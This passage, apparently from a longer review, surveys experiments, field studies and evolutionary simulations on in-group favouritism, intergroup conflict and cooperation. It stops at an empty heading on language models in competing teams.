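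Students may have abandoned the global pool because they couldn't see who was free-riding on it. The published version of the study, *Cooperation in local and global groups* (Fellner-Röhling and Lünser, 2014), supports this explanation, since global cooperation lasted only when members of the global group could observe one another's contributions. The larger group's size was therefore not the main obstacle, at least with eight people.

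Attachment to a real community didn't stop people from responding to a higher global return either. In *Leveling up?*, Gallier, Goeschl and colleagues (2019) had 616 people in Germany divide money between themselves, a group of four and a regional group of eight. Some knew that the group of four came from their own neighbourhood. People gave more to the regional group when its return was higher, and the increase was not significantly smaller among those who knew. People who felt strongly attached to their neighbourhood gave more to the local pool when they knew they were sharing it with neighbours. But these neighbourhoods were not in conflict, and Gallier and colleagues warn that the result may not hold in divided societies.

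### When helping one's own group harms the other

In the basic nested dilemma, people who give to their local group withhold help from the other group without reducing its earnings. *Parochial Cooperation in Nested Intergroup Dilemmas Is Reduced When It Harms Out-Groups* (Aaldering, Ten Velden and colleagues, 2018) compared this with a version in which local gifts also reduced the other group's earnings.

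The analysis of their first two experiments, at the University of Amsterdam, included 101 and 174 people. Each game had two groups of four, and each player had ten units. A unit given to the local pool returned half its value to each member of the giver's group, and a unit given to the global pool returned a quarter of its value to each of the eight players. In the harmful version, a unit given to the local pool also took a quarter of its value from each member of the other group.

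In both experiments, about 65 percent of people gave more to the local pool than to the global one, and fewer than 20 percent did the opposite. The payoffs alone could explain much of this apparent favouritism. The harmless local pool produced as much in total as the global pool and returned twice as much to the giver. A person who cared equally about both groups would still have preferred it if she valued her own money more than other people's.

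In the harmful version, where gifts to the local group also set the other group back, average local giving fell from 3.7 to 2.8 units in the first experiment and from 3.6 to 2.7 in the second. If people gave locally in order to get ahead of the other group, they should have given more in this version.

The fall came from prosocial people, who had earlier made a series of hypothetical choices and consistently shared points fairly with a stranger. Their local giving fell by about 2 units in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second. More self-interested people gave roughly the same amount whether or not their giving hurt anyone.

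A third experiment, with 169 people in the analysis, offered a harmless local pool, a harmful one and a global pool at the same time. Of their €10, people put an average of €2.90 in the harmless local pool, €0.90 in the harmful one and €2.10 in the global pool, and kept the rest. As in the IPD-MD game, most avoided the harmful pool when a harmless one helped their group as much. Even the less prosocial participants gave about €1.40 more to the harmless local pool than to the harmful one, while the more prosocial ones gave €2.60 more.

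This experiment also provides better evidence of favouritism. For half of the participants, Aaldering and colleagues raised the global return so that a euro in the global pool produced €3.20 in total, compared with €2 in the harmless local pool. Someone with even a little impartial goodwill should then have chosen the global pool. But these participants, including the prosocial ones, gave as much to the harmless local pool as those who faced the lower global return. So the people who were most careful not to hurt the other group still favoured their own when they could do so without hurting the other.

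In the second and third experiments, some participants first did a tiring task in which they named the colour of a word that spelled a different colour. The task had no clear effect on their choices, which suggests that people don't need much deliberation to avoid causing harm.

In all three experiments, people gave more to a pool when they expected their teammates to give to it too. Such expectations could keep members giving to the local pool even if most would be willing to switch to the global pool together. But participants reported their expectations after choosing, so their choices may have shaped what they expected.

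### A contest first, then a chance to cooperate

None of these people had fought the other group beforehand. Beekman and colleagues added an earlier conflict between the groups, and their experiment is one of the most direct tests of whether rivalry strengthens cooperation within groups and weakens it between them.

In the experiment, 300 students in Prague played in groups of three. Most groups began with ten rounds of a lottery contest against another group. Each student had 100 tokens a round, and the winning group received a prize of 300 tokens. Each member proposed an amount to spend, and all three had to spend the middle amount, so nobody could free-ride. Selfish students would have spent 25 tokens each. The students actually proposed about twice as much, and their proposals did not fall over the ten rounds.

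The students then played ten rounds of the nested dilemma with the same teammates. Some were paired with the group they had just fought, and others with a group that had fought someone else. Other groups played the nested dilemma without first having a contest. Each of the five conditions below had ten pairs of groups. The table shows how the students used their 100 tokens and how much they earned in an average round.

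| Global pool | Earlier contest | Kept | Given locally | Given globally | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | None | 59.2 | 7.7 | 33.2 | 137.0 |
| Doubles | Against a different group | 48.3 | 10.1 | 41.6 | 146.6 |
| Doubles | Against the same group | 46.4 | 15.0 | 38.6 | 146.1 |
| Triples | Against a different group | 36.1 | 5.4 | 58.5 | 219.6 |
| Triples | Against the same group | 48.0 | 7.5 | 44.5 | 192.7 |

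Beekman and colleagues conclude that conflict raises cooperation within groups and lowers it between them. Both effects appear in the results, but at different global returns and against different comparison groups.

The rise in local giving appeared when the global pool doubled. Students who faced their old rivals gave 15.0 tokens locally, about twice the 7.7 given by students with no earlier contest, a statistically significant difference. This may reflect loyalty to teammates, reluctance to help the rivals or both. Students who had competed against a different group had been through the same contest with their teammates, but they gave only 10.1 tokens locally, not significantly more than students with no contest. Competing alongside teammates therefore did not clearly increase local giving unless the old opponent was still there.

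Other evidence suggests that a shared fight doesn't always create lasting loyalty. In an experiment by Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), which Beekman and colleagues cite, people who had won a contest as allies then fought each other over the prize as hard as people who had never been allies.

Having already worked together might also explain the increase. The students in the contest had spent ten rounds as a team before the nested dilemma, whereas the others had done nothing together. A harmless shared task might also have made students more cooperative, but the experiment didn't include one.

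When the global pool tripled contributions, students cooperated less across groups if they faced their old rivals, giving that pool 44.5 tokens, compared with 58.5 if they faced a different group. The evidence is borderline, since chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4 to 6 times in 100, depending on the test. Still, the gap reduced average earnings by 12 percent.

Students who faced their old rivals gave 14 fewer tokens to the global pool than students who faced a new group. They kept about 12 of these for themselves and gave only 2 to their own group's local pool. At this return, past conflict made people less generous overall and did little to shift their giving to teammates.

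The weights from the worked example can explain this. If a student valued a teammate's token at 0.3, a token in the local pool would be worth 0.8 to her. She would never contribute to that pool, because a token she kept would be worth 1. A token in the tripled global pool would be worth more than 1 to her if she valued an outsider's token at more than about 0.13. If the contest had pushed her concern for outsiders below that level, she would have kept her tokens, and her teammates would have lost as much as her old rivals.

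When the global pool only doubled contributions, old rivals cooperated with each other almost as much as groups that had not met. They also gave slightly more to the global pool than groups with no history of conflict (38.6 tokens compared with 33.2), although this difference could be due to chance. So the experiment doesn't show that conflict reduced cooperation between groups. At the higher return, it can't test this, because every group had been through a contest.

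Making global cooperation more profitable also seemed less effective between old rivals. When the pool tripled instead of doubling, global giving was 17 tokens higher among groups that had not competed against each other, but only 6 tokens higher among old rivals, and only the first difference was statistically significant. Beekman and colleagues take this as a sign that people who have competed against a group hardly respond to the benefits of working with it.

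That conclusion needs a larger experiment. The two increases differ by 11 tokens, with a standard error of about 12, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations. Chance could easily produce a difference this large even if old rivals and new partners responded equally to the higher return.

### Hiding who was on which side

A later experiment found less damage to cooperation. In *Shadow of conflict* (Gross, De Dreu and Reddmann, 2022), 240 people played in groups of four. In some groups, two members spent 15 rounds attacking the other two, and then all four played 15 rounds of a public-goods game with peer punishment. Control groups played the public-goods game in both halves. There was no local pool, so former allies had no way to help only each other.

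Past conflict did not significantly reduce contributions. In the last round, people gave 51 percent of their endowment after a conflict and 52 percent without one. But groups with a past conflict fell behind in earnings, partly because of punishment. Their members used 34 percent of their opportunities to punish, compared with 23 percent in the control groups. They were also less harsh on free-riders and didn't change their behaviour when a former attacker punished them.

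Experience may explain some of this gap. The control groups had already played 15 rounds of the same game, and in those rounds they punished about as often as the groups with a past conflict did later.

In a third set of groups, Gross and colleagues hid who had attacked and who had defended. These people had been through the same conflict, but their contributions rose over the 15 rounds, and the unusual punishment patterns disappeared. The result fits Wit and Kerr's finding that people give more to the whole when they stop seeing it as two sides. This remedy has limits outside the laboratory, because people can often hide a political affiliation but not their language or ethnicity.

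### A member of both teams

Some people belong to both sides, such as a musician who plays in two bands or a researcher who works on two projects. In *Naturally occurring enhancements to competition for talent in teams*, Ramalingam, Stoddard and Walker (2021) studied whether two teams would work harder to win the loyalty of a shared member.

Five students formed two teams of three, with one student belonging to both. Each student had 20 tokens a round for 20 rounds, and a token in a team's pool returned 0.6 to each of that team's three members. The shared member always collected returns from both pools. In 12 sets of five students, she could split her tokens between the teams as she liked. In 11 other sets, she had to choose one team to give to each round.

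The table shows average contributions per round, separately for the team whose other two members gave more in the first round and the team whose other two members gave less.

| | Shared member can split her tokens | Shared member has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Shared member's gifts to both teams combined | 13.5 | 13.7 |
| Gift of each other member, more generous team | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Gift of each other member, less generous team | 6.2 | 11.3 |
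| Percentage of all tokens given | 52 | 62 |

The increase came from the team that had started out giving less, not from the shared member. When she could split her tokens, this team fell behind and stayed there, but when she had to choose, it gave almost as much as the other team. Her whole contribution then went to one team each round, which may have made it more worth competing for.

The overall rise from 52 to 62 percent was not statistically significant, and the less generous team's increase was significant on one test but not another. The team she chose showed the clearest difference. It gave 72 percent of its available tokens, significantly more than teams whose shared member could split her tokens. The team she passed over gave 47 percent. Part of that gap was probably because she chose teams that were already generous.

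This kind of competition is much less wasteful than a contest. A team attracts the shared member by contributing to a pool that benefits both her and its own members, and the other team loses only her next contribution.

Ramalingam and colleagues also tested whether teams would compete harder for a more valuable member. In 11 sets, the shared member had 40 tokens and could split them, so she could match her teammates' full contributions in both teams at once. The five players then gave 66 percent of what they could, although the increase over 52 percent was only weakly significant. In another 11 sets, she had the usual 20 tokens, but each was worth twice as much, whether she gave it or kept it. She could add as much value to the two teams as a member with 40 tokens, yet the pools received only 42 percent of their potential value. Her teammates seemed to match the number of tokens she gave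 rather than their value.

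## Field experiments, natural groups and comparisons across nations

Most of the teams in these experiments lasted an hour or two, whereas colleagues, neighbours and fellow citizens deal with one another for years. Researchers have looked for the pattern found in the laboratory among fruit pickers, employees, survivors of wars and citizens of different countries. The more serious the conflict they study, the less control they have over who experiences it, and the harder it is to establish cause and effect.

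### Teams and firms

*Constructive Intergroup Competition as a Solution to the Free Rider Problem* (Erev, Bornstein and Galili, 1993) compared three ways of paying people to pick oranges in an orchard: for each person's own fruit, for the team's joint harvest, or according to how the team's harvest compared with another team's. When team members shared the pay for their joint harvest, effort fell quickly and ended well below the level under individual pay. Competition between teams eliminated this loss. Bornstein and Erev see this as evidence that the effect of competition carries over to real work, where people differ in ability and decide from moment to moment how hard to try.

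The experimenters controlled the pay, so the pay schemes very probably caused the difference in effort. But the pickers may have responded to the money rather than to the rivalry. If four pickers share their pay equally, each receives only a quarter of what an extra crate earns, and a reward for beating another team adds to that quarter. Competition also did no more than make up for the loss that team pay had caused, so an employer who can count each picker's oranges doesn't need a rival team.

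Firms compete for much longer, and *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality* (Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele, 2018) examines whether this makes their employees more cooperative. It uses surveys that asked whether most people can be trusted, because laboratory studies have linked the answer both to people's own trustworthiness and to what they expect of others. The study did not observe cooperation at work directly.

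Francois and colleagues began with 614 American workers surveyed in 2004, and measured competition by the share of an industry's sales made by firms outside its 50 largest. It was about 1 percent for companies that make chocolate from cacao beans and 87 percent for used-car dealers. Among workers with similar incomes, education and other characteristics, those in more competitive industries were more likely to trust people, by 1.9 percentage points for every 10 points of competition. On this estimate, someone who works for a used-car dealer is about 16 percentage points more likely to trust people than someone who makes chocolate. Trusting people may prefer certain industries, though, so the researchers looked for cases in which the amount of competition changed.

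One such change came when American states began, in different years, to admit banks from other states. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. Trust had not been rising faster in these states before the reform. It stayed flat for about three years afterward and then began to climb. Francois and colleagues estimate that the reform added 1.6 percentage points a year to the share of people who trusted others. A nationwide trend is an unlikely explanation because the states reformed at different times. But easier credit can also bring jobs and higher incomes, which may themselves raise trust, and state averages don't show whether trust rose among employees whose firms had gained new rivals.

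The German data follow more than 6,400 workers surveyed in 2003, 2008 and 2013. About a quarter of the observations involved a move to another industry. Workers tended to become more trusting when they moved to a more competitive industry and less trusting when they moved to a less competitive one. On an index of competition that runs from 0 (a monopoly) to nearly 1 (many small firms), a rise of 0.1 was associated with a rise of 4.5 percentage points in the share who trusted others. (The paper's text gives a slope one-tenth as large, but only the larger one fits the published standard error.) The workers' trust had not started to rise before they moved, and those who went to more competitive industries did not earn more. This is the best field evidence because it compares people with their earlier selves. However, they chose to change jobs, and a new job differs from an old one in more than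 the number of competitors.

Francois and colleagues therefore added a laboratory experiment in Paris, where they could assign competition at random. People played a public-goods game in pairs for 19 rounds, with a new partner each time. Each player had €10 a round, and every euro put into the pool returned €0.75 to each partner. In the competitive version, the pool paid out only if the pair had contributed at least as much as another pair. Without competition, the typical contribution started at around €2 and fell below €1. With competition, it started at just under €5 and soon rose above €6. Afterwards, 67 percent of the people who had competed said that others could be trusted, compared with 51 percent of those who had not.

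Players seem to have become more trusting because they learned that people in general were more cooperative than they had thought. A large contribution by the opposing pair raised a player's trust as much as one by her own partner, even though it made it harder for her to win, so the higher trust did not come from gratitude to generous partners. In the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, by contrast, having a rival lowered people's regard for outsiders. One possible reason for the difference is that both pairs in Paris could succeed if they gave the same amount, whereas in the earlier experiments one group's prize was the other's loss.

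Francois and colleagues interpret their results as support for cultural group selection, the theory that cooperative norms spread because groups that have them outcompete other groups or are imitated by them. Darwinian Business' *Cultural group selection in the workplace* (2018) reports Oliver Curry's objection that virtually every theory of cooperation predicts more cooperation when it is more rewarding. The payoffs in the Paris experiment support his objection. Suppose a player's partner and both opponents give their full €10. In the ordinary game, she earns €17.50 if she keeps her money and €15 if she gives it. In the competitive game, she still earns €15 if she gives, but only €10 if she keeps her money, because her pair then loses its pool. Giving is therefore to her advantage even without a cooperative norm, as long as she expects the others to give.

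In *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, Liu, Lin and Xin (2014) had acquaintances play an investment game, in which one player sends money, the experimenters increase the amount, and the other player decides how much to return. People sent more when they were competing, either with members of their own group or with another group, than when they were not. But those competing with members of their own group were less trustworthy than those competing with another group or not competing at all.

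### After a war

Researchers can't assign people to a war, so they compare people who suffered more violence with others who suffered less, usually in the same country. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016) brought together 16 such papers, one of which covered 35 countries. They concluded that people who had experienced violence tended to cooperate more afterwards. These people joined more local groups, took on more community leadership and acted more generously in experimental games. The pattern was similar for men and women, children and adults, and victims and perpetrators, and it did not fade with time.

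Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Sierra Leone, where a civil war from 1991 to 2002 killed more than 50,000 civilians and drove about two million people, nearly half the population, from their homes. Bellows and Miguel used a survey of more than 10,000 households, conducted three to five years after the war. In 44 percent of the households, someone had died in the conflict. Bauer and colleagues report that people whose households had suffered directly were 6.5 percentage points more likely than others to attend community meetings and 2.6 points more likely to vote. They were also more likely to help maintain local roads.

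Victims of wartime violence may not be a random sample of the population. If fighters singled out the families of local leaders, for example, the victims would have been more active in their communities even before the war. Bauer and colleagues judge that exposure to violence in Sierra Leone was plausibly unrelated to such differences, in which case later differences between victims and non-victims could be attributed to the violence. Even then, the comparison can show the effect of suffering more violence but not the effect of having an enemy, because both groups lived through the same war. People who have lost relatives or a home may also join local groups because they need help, and would perhaps do the same after a flood.

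It was also unclear whether the extra cooperation extended beyond people's own groups. Bauer and colleagues suspected that it was strongest towards members of the same village or identity group, but they called this speculative because few studies had defined an outside group consistently. The evidence from Sierra Leone could not answer the question, since the rebels and the army both recruited from many ethnic groups. Bauer and colleagues warned that if their suspicion was right, closer communities would not necessarily lead to a broader peace.

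A much larger analysis has since strengthened that warning. Joan Barceló combined 172 studies from more than 50 countries, according to a summary on Poliscidata, a website about political science data. Wartime violence increased some forms of participation, but it did not increase voting, trust or altruism. It consistently made people more hostile towards former enemies, and made them identify with their own side and favour it more. Barceló found little sign that it hardened attitudes to groups that had taken no part in the conflict. This fits the finding by Böhm and colleagues that people in conflicts are hostile to particular opponents rather than to outsiders in general.

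Part of the disagreement with the 2016 review comes from treating different kinds of behaviour as one. FREE Policy Briefs (2025) describes one study from Kosovo which found that violence had reduced trust and another which found that it had increased political participation. Grosjean's study of 35 countries, which Bauer and colleagues reviewed, also found that victims trusted others less but were more likely to join civic organisations and take collective action. People may go to meetings after a war to demand compensation or protection, so attendance is weak evidence of goodwill.

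*Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?* comes closer to isolating the effect of violence itself. It used a natural experiment among Turkish conscripts, whose exposure to armed conflict depended largely on circumstances outside their control. People who live in a war zone may cooperate because they depend on one another for safety or support, but the design removed these reasons. Exposure to violence alone did not increase cooperation. It made the men more parochial, partly because of grievances and because violence had come to seem normal. If the same holds elsewhere, local cooperation after other wars probably rose because of the survivors' circumstances rather than a general psychological response to violence. However, young Turkish soldiers may respond differently from civilians or people in other countries.

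War can also make people less generous to anyone who might be dangerous. In *War exposure, altruism and the recalibration of welfare tradeoffs towards threatening social categories*, 1,521 refugees from Syria and Iraq made choices about people who differed in group, sex and age. The refugees were less altruistic towards outsiders, men and younger people, whom they tended to see as more threatening. Those with more experience of war showed a stronger bias. The researchers randomly varied the descriptions of these people, so the descriptions caused the differences in treatment, but they did not control how much war each refugee had experienced.

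### Compatriots and foreigners

Nationality is a milder test, because people often favour their compatriots even when no war or prize is at stake. The meta-analysis *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014) found that people cooperate somewhat more with members of their own group, by 0.32 standard deviations. The difference was 0.42 in social dilemmas, where each person's outcome depends on the other's choice, and 0.19 in games where one person decides how much to give. It came from people favouring insiders rather than treating outsiders worse.

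Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, measured cooperation among 18,411 people. Each participant had 10 units and could give any number to a partner, who received double that amount and could give in the same way. Participants made 12 such decisions, some with a compatriot, some with a foreigner and some with a person of unknown nationality. They gave about 41 percent of their units on average, and roughly 0.3 units more to compatriots than to the others.

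The gap was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 nations and was in the same direction in the other three. It was no larger when participants expected their choices to appear online under a pseudonym, so a wish to look loyal doesn't seem to explain it. People expected compatriots to give more, which may explain part of the gap. Favouritism was unrelated to how well a nation's institutions worked, how religious it was or how common infectious diseases had been there. It varied about ten times as much among people within a nation as between nations.

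Most of these decisions involved imaginary money. Romano and colleagues paid some participants in Brazil, India and Poland according to their choices, and found no difference in favouritism between paid and unpaid participants. Because each person had partners of different nationalities, the experiment also shows that knowing a partner's nationality is enough to change how people behave, though it doesn't show why. None of the participants were competing with another country.

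*Cross-national social preferences across 25 nations*, by Clemens, Orifici and colleagues, describes a later experiment on which foreigners people favour. In 2023, 6,182 people divided money between themselves and recipients from each of 25 countries, and their choices could affect their real pay. When the results appeared in November 2025, the University of Cologne's *People like to share* reported that almost 90 percent of participants had shared more with compatriots than with foreigners.

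People gave more to foreigners from culturally similar countries and from countries whose people they saw as similar to their own. They gave less when their country and the recipient's had a past or present conflict, or when they perceived one. People from wealthier countries tended to give more to recipients from poorer ones. Recipients from Ghana and Kenya received the most, and those from the United States and China were among the least favoured.

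This is compatible with the 42-nation study's finding that favouritism was "independent of cultural distance". That study tested whether culturally distant nations differ in how strongly they favour their own people, whereas Clemens and colleagues tested whether people give more to foreigners whose culture resembles theirs. Japan and Brazil could show equal favouritism towards their own citizens even if people in both countries preferred culturally similar foreigners to culturally distant ones.

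People also gave more to citizens of countries that voted like their own in the United Nations General Assembly, and less to citizens of countries their own had fought. Clemens suggests that such public feeling could limit what leaders can agree on. That is possible, but governments also shape what citizens think of other countries, and trade, history or geography could affect both generosity and relations between governments. The experiment measured private generosity and did not test support for any treaty or policy.

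Favouritism is widespread, but its strength may depend on the task more than the 42-nation results suggest. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* also found it in every country studied, but its strength varied substantially. People who were generous overall favoured insiders more than selfish people did, perhaps only because selfish people gave little to anyone.

International contact may widen the group that people want to help. Buchan, Grimalda and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Globalization and human cooperation*, with people from the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. In a nested dilemma, participants could give to a local pool or to a world pool that included people from other countries. People from more globalised countries gave more to the world pool relative to the local one, and so did people with more international connections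 themselves. Contact may have broadened their loyalties, but people who already care about foreigners may travel more or seek out work with them. Six countries are also too few to separate globalisation from wealth, education and other national differences.

### Competing harder with one's own group

Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024), in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, found that people fought compatriots more than foreigners. The researchers had predicted the reverse, as might be expected if people are kinder to compatriots. In their experiment, 12,863 people in 51 countries played the attacker-defender contest one against one. Each player had 10 units and either knew whether the opponent was a compatriot or a foreigner, or did not know the opponent's nationality.

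People spent about 0.35 units more on attacking a compatriot than on attacking anyone else, and about 0.28 units more on defending against one. These differences were small, but they went the same way in every country and left people poorer. People also spent more against opponents from nearby and culturally similar countries, although Clemens and colleagues found that people share more with those who resemble them.

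A second study involved 552 people in Nairobi from four ethnic communities: the Luo and Kikuyu, who have a history of violent conflict, and the Kamba and Luhya, who have a more peaceful one. People spent more on defence against members of their own community than against members of the others, but their attacks did not clearly differ. The history of conflict made no difference. This counts against the idea that past violence makes people fight their old opponents harder, though one small contest over money may be a poor measure of ethnic hostility.

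Romano and colleagues then had 300 people in Britain play both the contest and a trust game, which works like the investment game described earlier. The table shows how their choices changed when the other player was also British.

| Decision | Difference when the other person was British |
|---|---|
| Money sent in the trust game, out of 5 units | 0.33 units more |
| Money returned in the trust game | more |
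| Spending on attack, out of 10 units | 0.24 units more |
| Spending on defence, out of 10 units | no clear difference |

The same sample trusted compatriots more and attacked them harder. The two tendencies were unrelated, and some people showed both, some only one and some neither. People who identified strongly with Britain favoured compatriots more in the trust game, but did not treat them differently in the contest. Those who felt that competition with other Britons affected their own well-being attacked compatriots harder, but were no more or less likely to favour them in the trust game. These links rely on questionnaire answers, so they can only suggest an explanation.

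Within a group, cooperation increases what the members have, and competition decides who gets it. Some animals hunt together and then fight over the prey. Compatriots are more useful partners than distant strangers, but also more likely to want the same job, house or position. When resources seem scarce, a person may therefore trust her neighbours and still compete hardest with them.

A final experiment, with 552 people in newly formed groups of four, added a contest between groups. Each player had 5 units to use in a nested dilemma, with one pool for her own group and another shared with the other group. A unit earned her group the same amount in either pool, so favouring the group's own pool withheld help from outsiders without making the group richer. People favoured their group's pool more when they could win a bonus by putting more into it than the rival group put into its own.

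The experimenters decided who played for the bonus, so the contest caused the increase. But the bonus gave people a financial reason to favour their own group's pool, since units in the shared pool did not count towards it. The experiment doesn't show how much people would have favoured their own group's pool out of loyalty alone.

Afterwards, players could pay to reduce the earnings of people in either group. They were harsher towards low earners in their own group than towards low earners in the other, perhaps to avoid losing their own rank. With high earners, they were harsher towards those in the other group. Whether people favour or attack a member of their own group can therefore depend on whether that member threatens their position.

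Romano and colleagues point out that a group whose members fight one another should be at a disadvantage against a united rival. Conflict between groups might therefore suppress fighting within them. But in the 51-country study, fighting a compatriot did not make a nation more likely to lose to another, so it remains unclear whether people would have held back if a rival nation had stood to gain.

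## Evolutionary models and simulated agents

If united groups often defeated divided ones over thousands of years, those contests could have shaped how people treat insiders and outsiders. Nobody can observe that history, so researchers simulate many generations of competing groups and see which kinds of people survive.

### Why the groups have to differ

Suppose one group of 100 people has 80 cooperators and another has 20. A free-rider leaves 2 children on average in the first group and 1 in the second, where fewer people help. A cooperator leaves 0.2 fewer than a free-rider in the same group. In the next generation, cooperators fall from 80 to 78 percent of the first group and from 20 to 17 percent of the second. Yet they rise from 50 to 57 percent of the two groups combined, because the first group has many more children than the second.

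If each group instead starts with 50 cooperators, free-riders leave 1.5 children and cooperators 1.3 in both groups, and the share of cooperators falls from 50 to 46 percent. Cooperation can spread in this way only if some groups have many more cooperators than others. Migration makes groups more alike, so it hinders the spread of cooperation.

Eckel and colleagues built a similar process into their laboratory game by excluding the lowest-earning groups. But their students could anticipate exclusion and respond to it, whereas natural selection requires no foresight.

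### Altruism, hostility and war

*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) simulates 20 groups of 26 people, meant to resemble the hunter-gatherers of more than 7,000 years ago. Two imaginary genes determine each person's behavior. One makes them altruistic or not, and the other makes them either parochial (hostile to outsiders) or tolerant.

| Type | Pays for the public good | Gains from peaceful contact with outsiders | Fights in wars |
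|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | yes | no | yes |
| Tolerant altruist | yes | yes | no |
| Parochial non-altruist | no | no | no |
| Tolerant non-altruist | no | yes | no |

An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members of her group share. She gets back less than 0.001, so her net loss is about 0.009. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant member gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group, or up to 0.026 in total. People with higher payoffs have more children, so selection within a group favours tolerant non-altruists.

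War can reverse this. Suppose that 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another are parochial altruists, who fight in wars, and everyone else is tolerant. The chance that the groups meet peacefully is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 percent. If they don't, the chance of war equals the gap between their shares of fighters, which is 20 percent. The stronger group wins 60 percent of wars, and the rest are draws. Each fighter has a 14 percent risk of dying, whatever the result. If the weaker group loses, each of its remaining members, whether or not they fought, dies with a probability of 2.5 times the gap, or 50 percent. The winners' children replace the dead.

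Neither altruism nor parochialism does well alone. Tolerant altruists pay for the public good but never fight. Choi and Bowles keep group size fixed, so a generous group can't expand just by prospering. Parochial non-altruists give up the gains from peaceful contact and don't fight either. Only people with both traits can win territory for their group.

People also lose less by being hostile to outsiders as hostility spreads. If 85 percent of people in both groups are tolerant, a tolerant person can expect to gain about 0.016 from outsiders, which is more than she would lose by being altruistic. If only 15 percent are tolerant, peaceful meetings are so rare that she can expect to gain almost nothing, and a parochial person gives up very little.

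Fighters still do worse than the other members of their own group. In most situations, a person who became a parochial altruist would lose more than the 0.01 she gives up through altruism, even after counting her group's better chance of winning. Parochial altruists spread because evenly matched groups avoid war. Wars therefore tend to be between groups with many fighters and groups with few, so the benefits of victory go mostly to other fighters.

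The simulation in *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) starts with only tolerant non-altruists, so the other types can arise only by mutation. Over 50,000 generations, the population spends most of its time in one of two states. Parochial altruists make up about 4 percent of the population in the peaceful state and two thirds in the warlike one. The switch from peace to war can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Wars are most common when 40 to 70 percent of people are parochial altruists, and become rarer above that level because the groups are more evenly matched.

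In the model's warlike state, war kills 3.6 percent of the population in each generation. That isn't implausibly high, since it is less than a third of the rate that Choi and Bowles cite from archaeological and ethnographic evidence. The results depend more on assumptions about how people lived. In the model, a quarter of each group migrates every generation, and with more migration or larger groups, both war deaths and parochial altruists become rarer.

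Choi and Bowles claimed only that such traits could have evolved together, not that the two genes exist. According to Böhm and colleagues, most scholars now consider the genetic interpretation implausible, but the model may also describe preferences that change within a lifetime or over a few generations. That version also has a problem, because the model gives each person a single attitude towards all outsiders, whereas the Americans Böhm and colleagues studied favoured their own side more in some conflicts than in others.

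Some of this behaviour may be older than human warfare. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that chimpanzees also cooperate and stick together when another group threatens them.

### Repeated dealings and rival groups

A competing theory explains kindness to strangers without appealing to war. Our ancestors lived in small groups and usually met the same people again, so they benefited from treating every new acquaintance as a possible long-term partner. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) compared this theory with competition between groups, then combined the two.

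Efferson and colleagues simulated 40 groups of 24 people who played a game in pairs. The first player sends any part of her endowment to the second, and the amount doubles on the way. The second player then sends back any part of her own endowment, and that amount also doubles. Each person's strategy is an opening amount and a rule for responding to what she last received. The researchers tested 936 combinations of assumptions, with 50 populations for each.

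Repeated dealings failed to sustain cooperation, and a small example shows why. Suppose each player has 10 tokens a round. One type of cooperator always gives 8 tokens plus a fifth of what she last received. Another gives 2 tokens plus four fifths of what she last received. When they play among themselves, both types end up giving all 10 tokens and earning 20 a round, so selection favors neither, and chance decides which becomes more common.

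A mutant then appears who gives 2 tokens plus three fifths of what she received. Efferson and colleagues call this "ambiguous reciprocity", because she returns more than she receives from a stingy partner but less than she receives from a generous one. She earns about 17.7 tokens a round against the second type of cooperator and dies out. Against the first type, she gives about 7.7, receives 9.5 before doubling and earns 21.4, so she spreads. Once her strategy is common, players who always return less than they received replace her, and cooperation collapses. In the simulations, extending the game from 100 to 1,000 rounds hardly helped. Cooperation lasted only when the researchers ruled out ambiguous strategies.

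Competition between groups did little better. It supported cooperation only when three conditions held together:

- Only a third of each group migrated per generation, rather than two thirds.
- The outcome of a contest depended very strongly on which group was richer.
- People migrated before they played the game, so the gains from cooperation stayed in the group until the contest.

If people migrated after playing, they took their gains with them, so a cooperative group lost much of its advantage just before it had to compete with other groups. Cooperative groups also gained little when they competed with their own offshoots, which were just as cooperative.

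This explains some of the difference from the earlier model. Choi and Bowles assumed less migration than even the lower rate here, and in their model victory depends on how many fighters a group has rather than on wealth that migrants can carry away.

The two mechanisms worked much better together. In many cases they produced more cooperation than the sum of what each produced alone, which is what "super-additive" means. Repeated dealings allow cooperation to start, and rivalry between groups keeps it from breaking down, since groups in which it has broken down are poorer and tend to lose. This worked even though differences between groups accounted for only about 4 to 7 percent of the variation in strategies. Cooperation often survived high migration and contests that depended less on wealth, although it did not evolve under every set of assumptions.

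The combined simulations usually produced agents that started by giving generously to members of their own group and gave back more than they received. With outsiders, they started by giving little and gave back less.

Efferson and colleagues looked for the same pattern among the Ngenika and the Perepka, two farming groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. The groups lived about 30 kilometres apart, and nobody remembered any fighting between them. Players received 5 kina each, about half a good day's wage, and played the game once. They knew which group their partner came from but not who the partner was. The second player decided how much to return for each possible amount from 0 to 5 kina before learning what the first player had sent. The published statistics imply roughly 70 pairs.

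First players were much more generous to their own group than to outsiders. The odds that they would send a larger amount rather than a smaller one were 6.3 times as high with their own group, and the odds that second players would return a larger amount were 4.7 times as high. Second players also tended to return more than they received from their own group and less than they received from outsiders, as the combined model predicts.

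The match is striking but is weak evidence about the distant past. The experiment included no contest between the groups, so it can't show that rivalry made anyone more generous. People may instead have learned to trust those who share their customs, or treated members of their own group well because they deal with them every day. In the simulations, dealings with outsiders affected agents' success so little that chance partly shaped how agents responded to outsiders, which makes that half of the prediction easier to satisfy.

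### Language models in competing teams

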